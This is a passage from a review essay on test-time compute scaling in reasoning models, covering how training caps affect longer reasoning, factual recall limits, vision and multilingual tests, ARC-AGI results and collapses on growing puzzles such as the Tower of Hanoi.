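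The programming comparison may understate the loss. Even with 64,000 tokens, the original Qwen hit the limit on 45% of its LiveCodeBench attempts, and these normally scored zero. It might have scored higher with a larger budget or if forced to answer, which would have increased the trained model's deficit. The science comparison doesn't have this problem, because the original Qwen finished all of its attempts.

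The science and programming results also come from a single training run for each row of the table, so differences of one or two points mean little. The AIME results for the models trained on mathematics are more reliable because they come from three runs per model.

### Forcing the model to continue

If a model has only learned to stop early, making it continue should recover its lost accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues tried this with the Qwen model trained at 4,000 tokens, using budget forcing to extend its reasoning up to four times per answer. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, AIME accuracy did not change, but accuracy rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5 points on LiveCodeBench.

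Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that training had compressed the model's reasoning as well as taught it to stop. The test only partly supports this, because the four continuations added about 2,600 tokens on average. On AIME, that brings the total to roughly 7,600 tokens, far below the 27,320 that the original model wrote. The result shows that a few extra prompts to continue don't restore scaling, but the experiment didn't test what the model would do with another 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

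Setlur and colleagues also found that their e3 model used large budgets better when it kept thinking on its own, as it had learned to do, than when they forced it to continue by inserting "Wait" two to eight times. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that stating the budget in the prompt worked no better, because models not trained with such instructions largely ignored them.

### How training treats unfinished answers

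Zavidnyi and colleagues also varied the rule that unfinished attempts score zero and several other parts of the training. Every run started from Qwen3.5-4B, and the table shows AIME results as percentage points above or below that model. The reinforcement-learning runs had a cap of 8,000 tokens. The runs in the last two rows used supervised fine-tuning on solutions with at most about 4,000 tokens of reasoning.

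| Training | At 8,000 tokens | At 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Unfinished attempts ignored | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Extra penalty for nearing the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Answer forced from unfinished attempts | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Strong pull towards the original model | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| Imitating naturally short solutions | −1.4 | +4.3 |
| Imitating solutions cut short | +9.3 | −38.4 |

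Ignoring the unfinished attempts stopped them from discouraging long reasoning, but this helped little because every attempt that earned a reward still fit under the cap. The extra penalty, which grew over the last 512 tokens before the cap, increased the loss at 64,000 tokens.

Forcing an answer from unfinished attempts nearly removed the loss, but it also nearly removed the gain at the cap. This is probably because training does little to encourage a model to finish in time if it gets an answer either way. The model still ran out of tokens in the ordinary 8,000-token test, where answers were not forced.

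The two fine-tuning runs distinguish the effect of short reasoning from that of interrupted reasoning. Both trained the model on its own correct solutions. One run used solutions the model had finished naturally within 4,096 tokens, and this left scaling intact. The other used solutions from cases where the researchers had cut the model off during a longer solution and made it answer, and this badly damaged scaling. Training on short solutions is therefore not enough to cause the problem, and the problem is not specific to reinforcement learning.

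The same distinction can explain why failed attempts made chains longer in e3 and shorter here. A wrong attempt that ended on its own contains the token that stops the reasoning, and training makes that token less likely. An attempt that hit the cap contains no such token, so training makes the continued reasoning less likely. The effect on length therefore depends on whether most failures end before the cap or at it. Zavidnyi and colleagues deliberately chose caps that the original models often hit. Setlur and colleagues recommend a cap under which most attempts can finish, and their 4,000-token model levelled off much as the Qwen models did.

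Problem difficulty works the same way. The Qwen model trained on easy GSM8K problems seldom hit its cap and kept most of its ability to use a larger budget on AIME. This is consistent with e3's success with easy problems, although the two groups used different models and no single experiment has varied all the factors at once.

### Longer training chains and unfamiliar problems

Training with a higher cap on reasoning length takes more compute, so developers have a reason to stop raising the cap once accuracy on familiar problems levels off. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on unfamiliar problems could keep rising if the cap was raised past that point. They found this both when they varied the number of loops used to train a looped transformer on a synthetic task and when they varied the token budget in reinforcement learning on mathematics.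 In the mathematics experiment, the unfamiliar problems came from other mathematical topics.

One of their theoretical examples shows how longer reasoning could have this effect without adding any ability. Five points, numbered 0 to 4, form a ring, and the right answer is always the next point around the ring. Training covers points 0 to 3 but not 4. A model that answers in one step can give any answer for 4 and still make no mistakes in training.

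Now suppose the model must repeat one learned move six times and is trained only on where it ends up. Moving one place round the ring still works, because six moves round five points have the same result as one. If the model gets the four training points right, it must also get the fifth, point 4, right. For example, if six moves took 4 to 1, then 1, 2, 3 and 4 would form a smaller ring, and no move repeated six times can advance every point in a ring of four by exactly one place.

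The example is deliberately extreme, and more repetitions do not always help. With seven repetitions, the model could again send 4 to 1. Xue and colleagues proved that, for a suitable ring size, most repetition counts above some threshold work. For a ring of 2,311 points, at least three quarters of those counts work.

The second example from Xue and colleagues is closer to the regression theory of Javanmard and colleagues, in which a layer trained to answer in one pass learned corrections that fitted the family of problems it was trained on and could overshoot on another. Xue and colleagues trained a similar layer to take several steps before its answer was scored. More steps moved it towards ordinary gradient descent, a general procedure that depends less on the training family, while the error on familiar problems stayed at zero. In a second mechanism they describe, shortcuts remain possible,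 but the usual pressure towards simple solutions makes a model rely on them less as the number of steps grows.

These results compare models trained with different reasoning budgets, so rising accuracy across them is not compute extrapolation, which requires a single model to improve as its test budget grows. They do give a reason to expect that a low training cap causes unnoticed harm on unfamiliar problems. Zavidnyi and colleagues' results for Qwen are consistent with this, but the differences are too small and the training runs too few to confirm it. Doubling the cap from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens reduced the deficit at 64,000 tokens by 6.9 points on science and 8 points on programming, compared with 5.6 points on AIME.

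### Summarising and starting again

A model can also think longer in total without writing one very long chain. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to reason in rounds. At the end of each round, the model either answers or writes a summary of its progress. The next round starts with only the original question and the latest summary, so the model's context stays short.

Reasoning in rounds avoids three problems with a single long chain, which takes a lot of compute, eventually fills the model's context window, and is hard to use fully because models often fail to use information in the middle of a long text. It may also help models reason for longer than they did in training, since each round can be about as long as the training rounds even when the total is much longer.

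In the first of two training stages, the researchers split existing worked solutions into segments of up to about 6,000 tokens, had another model summarise the progress after each segment in up to about 1,000 tokens, and fine-tuned their model on the result to teach it the format. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics to teach it when to summarise and what to keep. They gave every round in an attempt the same reward, based on the final answer. An optional second reward favoured correct attempts that took fewer rounds.

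Yan and colleagues report that the method improved the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, by 21% on AIME 2024, which was 9% more than conventional reinforcement learning with a single long chain. On GPQA Diamond, which tests science rather than the mathematics used in the reinforcement learning, the improvement was about a quarter as large, at 5%, and 4% more than with the conventional method. The method also reduced the time per answer on AIME 2025 by about a third, and they report that its advantages extended to programming and to the larger Qwen3-4B-Base.

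Tillman expects better context management to raise both the ceiling and the slope of compute extrapolation, and working in rounds is one way to manage context. But Yan and colleagues measured their gains by comparing training methods. A model that works in rounds also has a training cap, the maximum number of rounds, and researchers would have to let it run past that cap to measure compute extrapolation. Errors in the summaries could then matter more, because if a summary leaves out a useful step, the model can't use that step in later rounds without working it out again.

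## Released models on other subjects, languages and new problems

Outsiders can run a released model at several effort settings and compare the gains across subjects, even without knowing how it was trained. Such tests show large gains in some unfamiliar games but very little improvement on questions that depend on recalling a fact.

### A baseline from 2025

In 2025, when most of the evidence on reasoning models still came from mathematics, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft published a broad survey, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, which tested four conventional models and five reasoning models on eight benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over five runs, by GPT-4o, a conventional model, and two reasoning models.

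| Task | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 7.3 | 73.3 | 56.0 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 26.9 | 67.5 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 48.1 | 76.7 | 73.0 |
| Finding a meeting time under constraints | 27.9 | 86.1 | 79.2 |
| Logical satisfiability | 13.0 | 88.9 | 81.3 |
| Shortest round trip | 10.2 | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| Mazes | 45.1 | 80.0 | 47.5 |
| Maps described in words | 66.4 | 83.8 | 76.8 |

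o1 outscored GPT-4o by 66 points on AIME 2025, 58 on meeting times and 76 on satisfiability, so the advantage of reasoning models extended well beyond mathematics. But R1 hardly beat GPT-4o on mazes, and Google's Gemini 2 Flash Thinking scored 5 points below the conventional Gemini 2.0 Pro on the maps. The models in the table differ in much more than how long they think, so it shows how well each one scored but not how scores change with thinking time.

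Longer chains did not always give better answers. On AIME 2025, R1 wrote at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored about the same. Among the science questions, every reasoning model wrote more tokens on chemistry and biology but did worse on them.

Gains also shrank as problems became harder, at a rate that depended on the task. When meeting times became harder to find, the models wrote longer chains and kept much of their accuracy. On the round trips, accuracy fell quickly, and chains stopped getting longer at about the sixth of eight difficulty levels.

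### What a perfect checker would add

Balachandran and colleagues also measured pass@5, the score a model would get if a perfect checker chose among five answers. Every model improved. On satisfiability, where a program can check answers, GPT-4o's score rose from 13% to 35%, still far below o1's average of 89%. On the science questions, it rose from 48% to 74%, only 3.5 points below the best reasoning model's average. The researchers infer from this narrow gap that a conventional model could nearly match the reasoning models by learning to pick its best answer.

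The science questions are multiple choice, so that result is weaker evidence than it looks, and the open-ended tasks are a better guide. With four options, at least one of five random guesses is right 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). A perfect checker would therefore bring even a model that guessed at random close to the best reasoning model's score.

With up to 256 attempts and the same kind of checker, GPT-4o went from 42% to 95% on easy round trips, nearly matching o1. It did not improve significantly on hard ones. Extra attempts helped only where GPT-4o already had a reasonable chance of success, as the p^k model of repeated guessing predicts.

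### Questions that depend on recall

Newer evidence comes from narrower studies. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. Two of the three benchmarks, SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric, mostly need a single fact, such as who won a certain award in 2010. The third, FRAMES, requires combining several facts, as in "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" The researchers varied the effort setting or thinking budget where a model had one. For the open DeepSeek and Qwen models, they added "Wait" up to 12 times.

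Accuracy did not rise consistently with more test-time compute for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three benchmarks. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort. The clearest exceptions were Google's Gemini 2.5 models, whose SimpleQA accuracy rose by over 6 points between budgets of 256 and 1,024 tokens. They often used up the 256-token budget before they finished reasoning. Raising the budget from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

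False answers often became more common at higher effort. On SimpleQA, they rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. This was mainly because the models attempted more questions. Most of the prompts told them to say "I don't know" unless they were sure, and 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new false answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers at high effort, but in 93% of the cases where it avoided one, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

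A curve that shows only accuracy would miss both changes. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 50. If it later gets 40 right, gets 35 wrong and declines 25, its accuracy is the same, but someone relying on its answers is much worse off. Zhao, Hooi and Ng therefore recommend reporting accuracy, false answers and refusals together.

They also suggest that long chains cause something like confirmation bias, in which the model invents details that support an early guess. In one example, gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005 without any new evidence. Their evidence from SimpleQA is less convincing. The wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17% at high effort, but the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so on average the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens.

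### Why thinking can't supply a missing fact

Zhao, Hooi and Ng explain the flat curves with an argument from information theory. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from the question or from other facts. If the model never learned the date, it has no basis for favoring any of the 365 possible dates.

The true answer can affect the model's output only through training. Training shapes the model, the model writes a chain of thought, and the chain leads to the final answer. Information about the truth can get lost at each of these stages, but no stage can add any. In symbols, with A for the true answer and I for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another,

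I(A; final answer) ≤ I(A; chain of thought) ≤ I(A; trained model)

All three quantities are conditional on the question. The result holds for a chain of any length and for a vote over many samples, because both only process what the same model produces.

A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. If there are m equally likely candidates and the trained model contains I bits of information about the right one,

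accuracy ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ m

For a birthday, log₂ 365 is about 8.5, so a model with 4 bits of information can be right at most 59% of the time. With no information, the formula gives a limit of 12%, well above the 0.3% accuracy of a pure guess.

The theorem doesn't rule out gains from thinking, because a quick answer may use only part of what the model knows. A model may have learned that Picasso died in 1973 and that *The Dark Side of the Moon* came out in 1973 without seeing the two facts together. A chain of thought can recall each fact and combine them. The theorem's limit doesn't apply in mathematics, because the question already determines the answer and the only difficulty is working it out.

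Switching thinking on can make a large difference to accuracy. The table shows the percentage of questions that three models answered correctly without thinking (or with almost none, for GPT-5) and with a modest amount, averaging about 470 to 740 tokens.

| Model | SimpleQA, without | SimpleQA, with | FRAMES, without | FRAMES, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 64.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 50.4 | 52.8 |
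| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 18.3 |

Part of GPT-5's gain on FRAMES came from attempting more questions, as it had declined 75% of them without thinking. But its answers also became more reliable, with accuracy on the questions it attempted rising from 58% without thinking to 81% with it. Qwen3-14B gained on FRAMES but not on SimpleQA, which suggests that it could combine facts it knew but lacked many of the rarer ones. The improvement Chaudhry and colleagues found in Gemini after reasoning training also fits this explanation, since the model had already learned the facts it needed to combine.

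Nobody has measured how much information a commercial model contains about a given fact. The theorem therefore explains why accuracy must level off at some point, but it can't show that these models had reached their limit. They may have contained answers that their longer chains failed to retrieve.

A more direct test gave GPT-5 mini a search tool. On 200 questions about obscure, interlinked facts, more test-time compute raised its accuracy with the tool from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised false answers by over 10 percentage points. The model and subject were the same in both cases, so a model whose accuracy on factual questions doesn't rise with more compute isn't necessarily bad at reasoning about them.

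### Looking at a picture and reasoning about it

When a prompt includes a picture, the model has to extract the information it needs from the image. Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 open models that accept images and text. The models were prompted to think step by step but had not been trained to reason with reinforcement learning, so the results show more about how extra tokens help with different tasks than about how reasoning training transfers.

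The researchers compared limits of 300 and 1,024 tokens and had the model answer if it ran out of tokens, so unfinished chains can't explain the differences. The table gives the change in percentage points at the larger limit for three sizes of Qwen3-VL with a single chain of thought.

| Benchmark | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath (mathematics with diagrams) | +11.3 | +6.0 | +7.3 |
| LogicVista (visual logic puzzles) | +7.4 | +0.4 | +3.1 |
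| RealWorldQA (questions about photographs) | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0.0 |

The extra tokens helped with mathematics and, to varying degrees, with logic, but made almost no difference to questions about what a photograph shows. Sammani and colleagues conclude that extra computation often harms perception, but the greatest harm in the table came from another method, in which the model repeatedly revised its own answer. Three older Qwen models scored about 20 points lower on RealWorldQA when they did this than when they answered at once. That looks more like the harmful corrections in the regression theory than a general effect of long chains. The researchers also briefly checked GPT-5.2, a stronger commercial model, and found a smaller version of the problem.

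One reason may be that the models stop using the image. Attention to the image was highest at the start of a reasoning chain and then declined. When the researchers deleted the image from the model's memory after about 200 tokens, accuracy hardly changed. Later steps therefore rely mostly on what the model has already extracted. That is enough to continue a calculation, but not to correct a detail the model misread at the start. The test doesn't show whether the models would have done better if they had used the image more in later steps.

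### The same mathematics in other languages

Translating a problem changes the language but not the mathematics. In *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of competition problems in 55 languages. They also trained a small reasoning model, MR1-1.5B, on 100,000 R1 solutions translated by GPT-4o, and used budget forcing to vary the length of its reasoning.

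Budget forcing raised the model's score on the English AIME by 20 points, but by an average of only 1.94 points in the other languages. The English test had 30 problems, so 20 points is six problems. The 1.94-point figure is averaged over many languages, so it is less likely to be due to chance on a few problems.

Difficulty seems to matter as well as language. In another experiment, models wrote several answers and a larger model picked the best. On the easier MATH-500 problems, scores rose steadily across languages as the models wrote more answers. On the AIME, the smaller model's English score rose from 16.7% to 36.7%, but in the other languages extra answers made little difference and sometimes lowered the score. Son and colleagues suggest that the models rarely produced a good solution in those languages, so the larger model often had none to pick. If so, the lack of improvement is partly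 due to the models' low skill at AIME problems in those languages.

Translation errors may also have made some problems harder, although the researchers checked that the equations and answers were unchanged. The models have only 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and date from early 2025, so the gap may be much smaller in current models.

### When the best length is a short one

The most useful amount of thinking also depends on how difficult a problem is within one subject. In *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on about 1,300 mathematics problems. Each problem had three correct solutions, averaging about 1,500, 2,500 and 3,700 tokens, and the models learned to write short, medium or long solutions on request.

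Low effort worked best on the school problems of GSM8K, while medium and high effort were more useful on harder problems. Yang and colleagues describe this as a difference between domains, but all three of their test sets are mathematics, so they did not test whether, for example, law needs longer chains than chemistry.

The longer training solutions also contained more wrong turns, even though they all ended with the right answer, so the models may have learned to make more mistakes at high effort. If the long solutions had contained fewer wrong turns, high effort might have wasted tokens on easy problems without lowering accuracy.

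### Games designed to be new

Most benchmarks test subjects that appear somewhere in a model's training data. ARC Prize tries to avoid this with tasks that need very little prior knowledge. ARC-AGI-2 uses grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 uses games that come with no explanation, so the player has to work out even the goal.

The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched in March 2026. By November, several had almost perfect scores. The table shows some of the percentages from ARC Prize's *Results*.

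| Model | Released or tested | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | 83.9 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
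| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 95.8 | 100 |

These are single scores without effort settings or costs, so they don't show how much of the progress came from longer thinking. ARC Prize also published ARC-AGI-3 results at every effort setting for GPT-6 Astra, the model used in the opening section to illustrate the effect of the harness. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The costs below are for the whole test.

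| Effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider's harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The rise from low to maximum effort with the standard harness is good evidence that thinking longer can help in an unfamiliar setting. However, the model did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.

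Higher effort mostly made the test cheaper to run, probably because a model that understands a game sooner finishes it in fewer turns, which can save more tokens than the extra thinking uses. In the provider's harness, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out the gap between the two columns of scores. As ARC Prize describes it, the provider's harness manages the model's memory and doesn't supply the rules of the games, so the headline goes too far. But the gap does show how easily the effects of memory can be mistaken for reasoning ability. With no reasoning effort, changing the harness raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%, a larger gain than any amount of thinking produced in the standard harness. OpenAI had already noticed the problem with GPT-5.6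 Sol, and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled its score.

Scores in ARC Prize's results may therefore differ between rows because of the harness as well as the model. The GPT-6 entry matches the result Astra got in the provider's harness, not the 62.7% it got in the standard harness.

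### How much practice on similar puzzles explains

The games used to test Astra were not public, so it is unlikely to have memorised them, but its developers could still have trained it on many similar games. ARC Prize's published results don't include how much training of this kind any of the models had. Without that information, nobody can tell how much of the gains came from such training and how much from a more general ability to learn.

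Some evidence suggests that practice matters for the grid puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's technical report, argues that leading models could still reason only within the limits of their knowledge, and that this had led to new forms of benchmark contamination. Two models in the table above, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 2 Small, score about 80% on ARC-AGI-2 but below 6% on ARC-AGI-3. Familiarity with grid puzzles could explain this gap, although the ARC-AGI-3 games also require exploration and memory, which the puzzles don't.

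Entrants in ARC Prize's annual competition build systems specifically for its puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 test rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The best system in the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%. These scores are evidence of what systems designed for a benchmark can achieve, but not of what a general model can do with an unfamiliar task.

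Practice does not always help enough, however. The small models that Nishat and colleagues trained on generated puzzles still solved very few of the original ARC-AGI ones. Some puzzles can also be solved without earlier practice. ARC Prize describes CompressARC, a tiny system that starts each puzzle from random settings and trains on that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of a test set from ARC-AGI-1, the easiest of the three generations, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. All of its computation happens at test time, but it uses that computation for training rather than for a chain of thought.

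The 2026 scores are best read as evidence that current models can learn the rules of a new, self-contained game while playing it, and that thinking longer helps when their memory is poor. It is still unknown how unfamiliar the games were to the models. ARC Prize stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

### Open problems in mathematics

In autumn 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Earlier work had lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to about 2.37. In November, OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. This means that the fastest possible method for multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. OpenAI also formalized the exponent in Lean,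 a program that checks proofs. In December, Anthropic released a solution by its model Claude to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero subspace, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

The large reasoning models produced arguments that nobody had found before, so they could not have copied them from their training data. These results are strong evidence against the broadest version of the claim by Zhao, Tan and colleagues that chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage outside the training distribution. Their experiments used small transformers trained on only two letter operations.

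However, they did so in mathematics, one of the most heavily trained subjects. The problems were new, but the definitions, standard techniques and form of a proof were familiar. Long searches also depend on good checking, which is unusually easy to do in mathematics. Success here is therefore much weaker evidence about subjects where models have had less training and mistakes are harder to detect.

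OpenAI found it odd that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, scored low on simple two-dimensional puzzle games. Better memory settings later raised its scores, which suggests that much of the difference came from how the model was connected to the games. This makes it hard to infer performance in one setting from success in another.

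Neither the matrix multiplication result nor the invariant subspace result appears to have been published with a test-time scaling curve. A solved problem is a single success, often one that a company chose to announce, and it doesn't show how many other problems the same system failed to solve. To draw a curve, the companies would have to choose a set of open problems in advance, run the same model on all of them with several different amounts of test-time compute, and publish the failures along with the proofs. They would also need to measure the effects of longer reasoning chains, more attempts and more agents separately, since any of these could account for a breakthrough.

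## Released models on puzzles of growing size and on tasks with misleading cues

Researchers can also test released models on puzzles that keep the same rules but grow longer. Accuracy falls to zero on large puzzles, and some models use fewer reasoning tokens on them than on smaller ones, even with plenty of their token budget left. Other tests surround a simple question with misleading details. Some models do worse on these questions when they use more reasoning tokens.

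### Four puzzles and a collapse

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four types of puzzle at increasing sizes. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked each one.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
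| Checkers Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, moving only forward | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents; no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present | 11 for three pairs and a boat for two |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

The researchers compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and DeepSeek R1, with their conventional counterparts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and DeepSeek V3. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens and took 25 samples at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, the conventional models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On large puzzles, both kinds failed completely, no matter how many attempts they had. Claude with thinking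 on solved nearly every Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks but almost none with eight.

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, the chains became shorter, although most were well below the token limit. Chain length fell most in OpenAI's o3-mini and least in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a limit on how well reasoning models scale with test-time compute. Raising the token limit can't help a model that stops well before reaching it. But the experiment let the models stop on their own, so it doesn't show what they would have done if made to continue.

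In another experiment, the prompt included an algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. The researchers take this as evidence that the models struggle to carry out steps as well as to find them. This is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm determines every move. The Checkers Jumping algorithm tries each legal move and backtracks from dead ends, so the models still had to search for the solution.

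### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Lawsen (2025) argues in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the design of the test caused the apparent failures. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer can list the moves for only 12 or 13 disks, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. The River Crossing tests also marked models as failing on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

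Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of a full list of the 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials to estimate accuracy precisely.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the remaining failures happened well within the models' token limits. An eight-disk solution has 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, and the models typically made their first mistake after 40 to 50 moves. Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapses before the limit and suggests that models misjudge how many tokens they have left. This could explain why a model doesn't finish its list of moves, but not why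 it makes a wrong move near the beginning.

The program test measures a different ability. Writing a Tower of Hanoi program is a standard programming exercise, so a model that does it knows the method but may still be unable to carry out hundreds of moves reliably. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools for a similar reason. The program is still the better choice for someone who only needs the puzzle solved.

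Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the output limit in another way. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still did much worse with about eight disks or more. When two copies took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks and often moved back and forth without making progress.

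On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, Gemini succeeded reliably with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This puzzle is easy because two pairs can repeatedly cross and send one pair back with the boat, without breaking the rule, until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Gemini did much worse with four or five pairs when the boat held only three people, because few sequences of moves are legal. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini also had little trouble with a boat for two, although the models in the original study had mostly failed with three pairs and a boat of that size.

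### How small errors add up

A model's accuracy can collapse as puzzles grow, even if its accuracy on each move stays the same. If it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't correct a mistake, its chance of solving a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks is p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. The table gives this chance as a percentage.

| Disks | Moves | 99% reliable per move | 99.9% reliable per move |
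|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 | 88 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.01 | 36 |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2 |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time solves most five-disk puzzles and almost no nine-disk ones. If it made a tenth as many mistakes, its accuracy would collapse only about three disks later, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A collapse in accuracy therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has failed to generalise its method to larger puzzles.

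R1's results fit this account. It solved 18% of puzzles with eight disks and none with nine. With the same reliability per move, it would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts.

Claude's results fit constant reliability per move less well. If it solved 97% of five-disk puzzles, constant reliability would predict 77% success with eight disks, but it failed almost completely there. It also got more than 100 moves into the ten-disk puzzle but made a mistake before move 50 with twelve disks. Its reliability per move probably fell as the puzzles grew, as it did for the small models in the shortest-path and Atom-Task experiments.

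A model that got each move right 99% of the time would solve the 11-move River Crossing puzzle about 90% of the time, but the models typically made a mistake by about the fourth move. The puzzle's length therefore doesn't fully explain their failures. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing examples are scarce on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. Of the four puzzles, River Crossing is the best candidate for an unfamiliar problem. The Tower of Hanoi is familiar, and its larger versions mainly take more moves.

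To test whether random sampling caused the failures, Shojaee and colleagues also ran R1 at temperature zero, where it always chooses the most likely next token. R1 then failed at eight disks, one fewer than before. This shows that random sampling did not cause the collapse, but it doesn't rule out an accumulation of errors, because the most likely token can also be wrong.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives more direct evidence that errors accumulate. Models had to write the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle whose disks were randomly labelled, so a memorised list of moves was useless. Accuracy collapsed as the number of requested moves grew, and the decline matched the curve expected from small random errors adding up.

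### Exponential falls and longer chains

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how accuracy falls with problem size in five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to add n numbers, check whether n brackets were properly nested, say whether a string of n binary digits had an even or odd number of ones, or find the number at a given position in a list. Problem sizes ranged from 2 to 500, with 100 problems at each size.

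Accuracy fell roughly exponentially:

accuracy = floor + (starting accuracy − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

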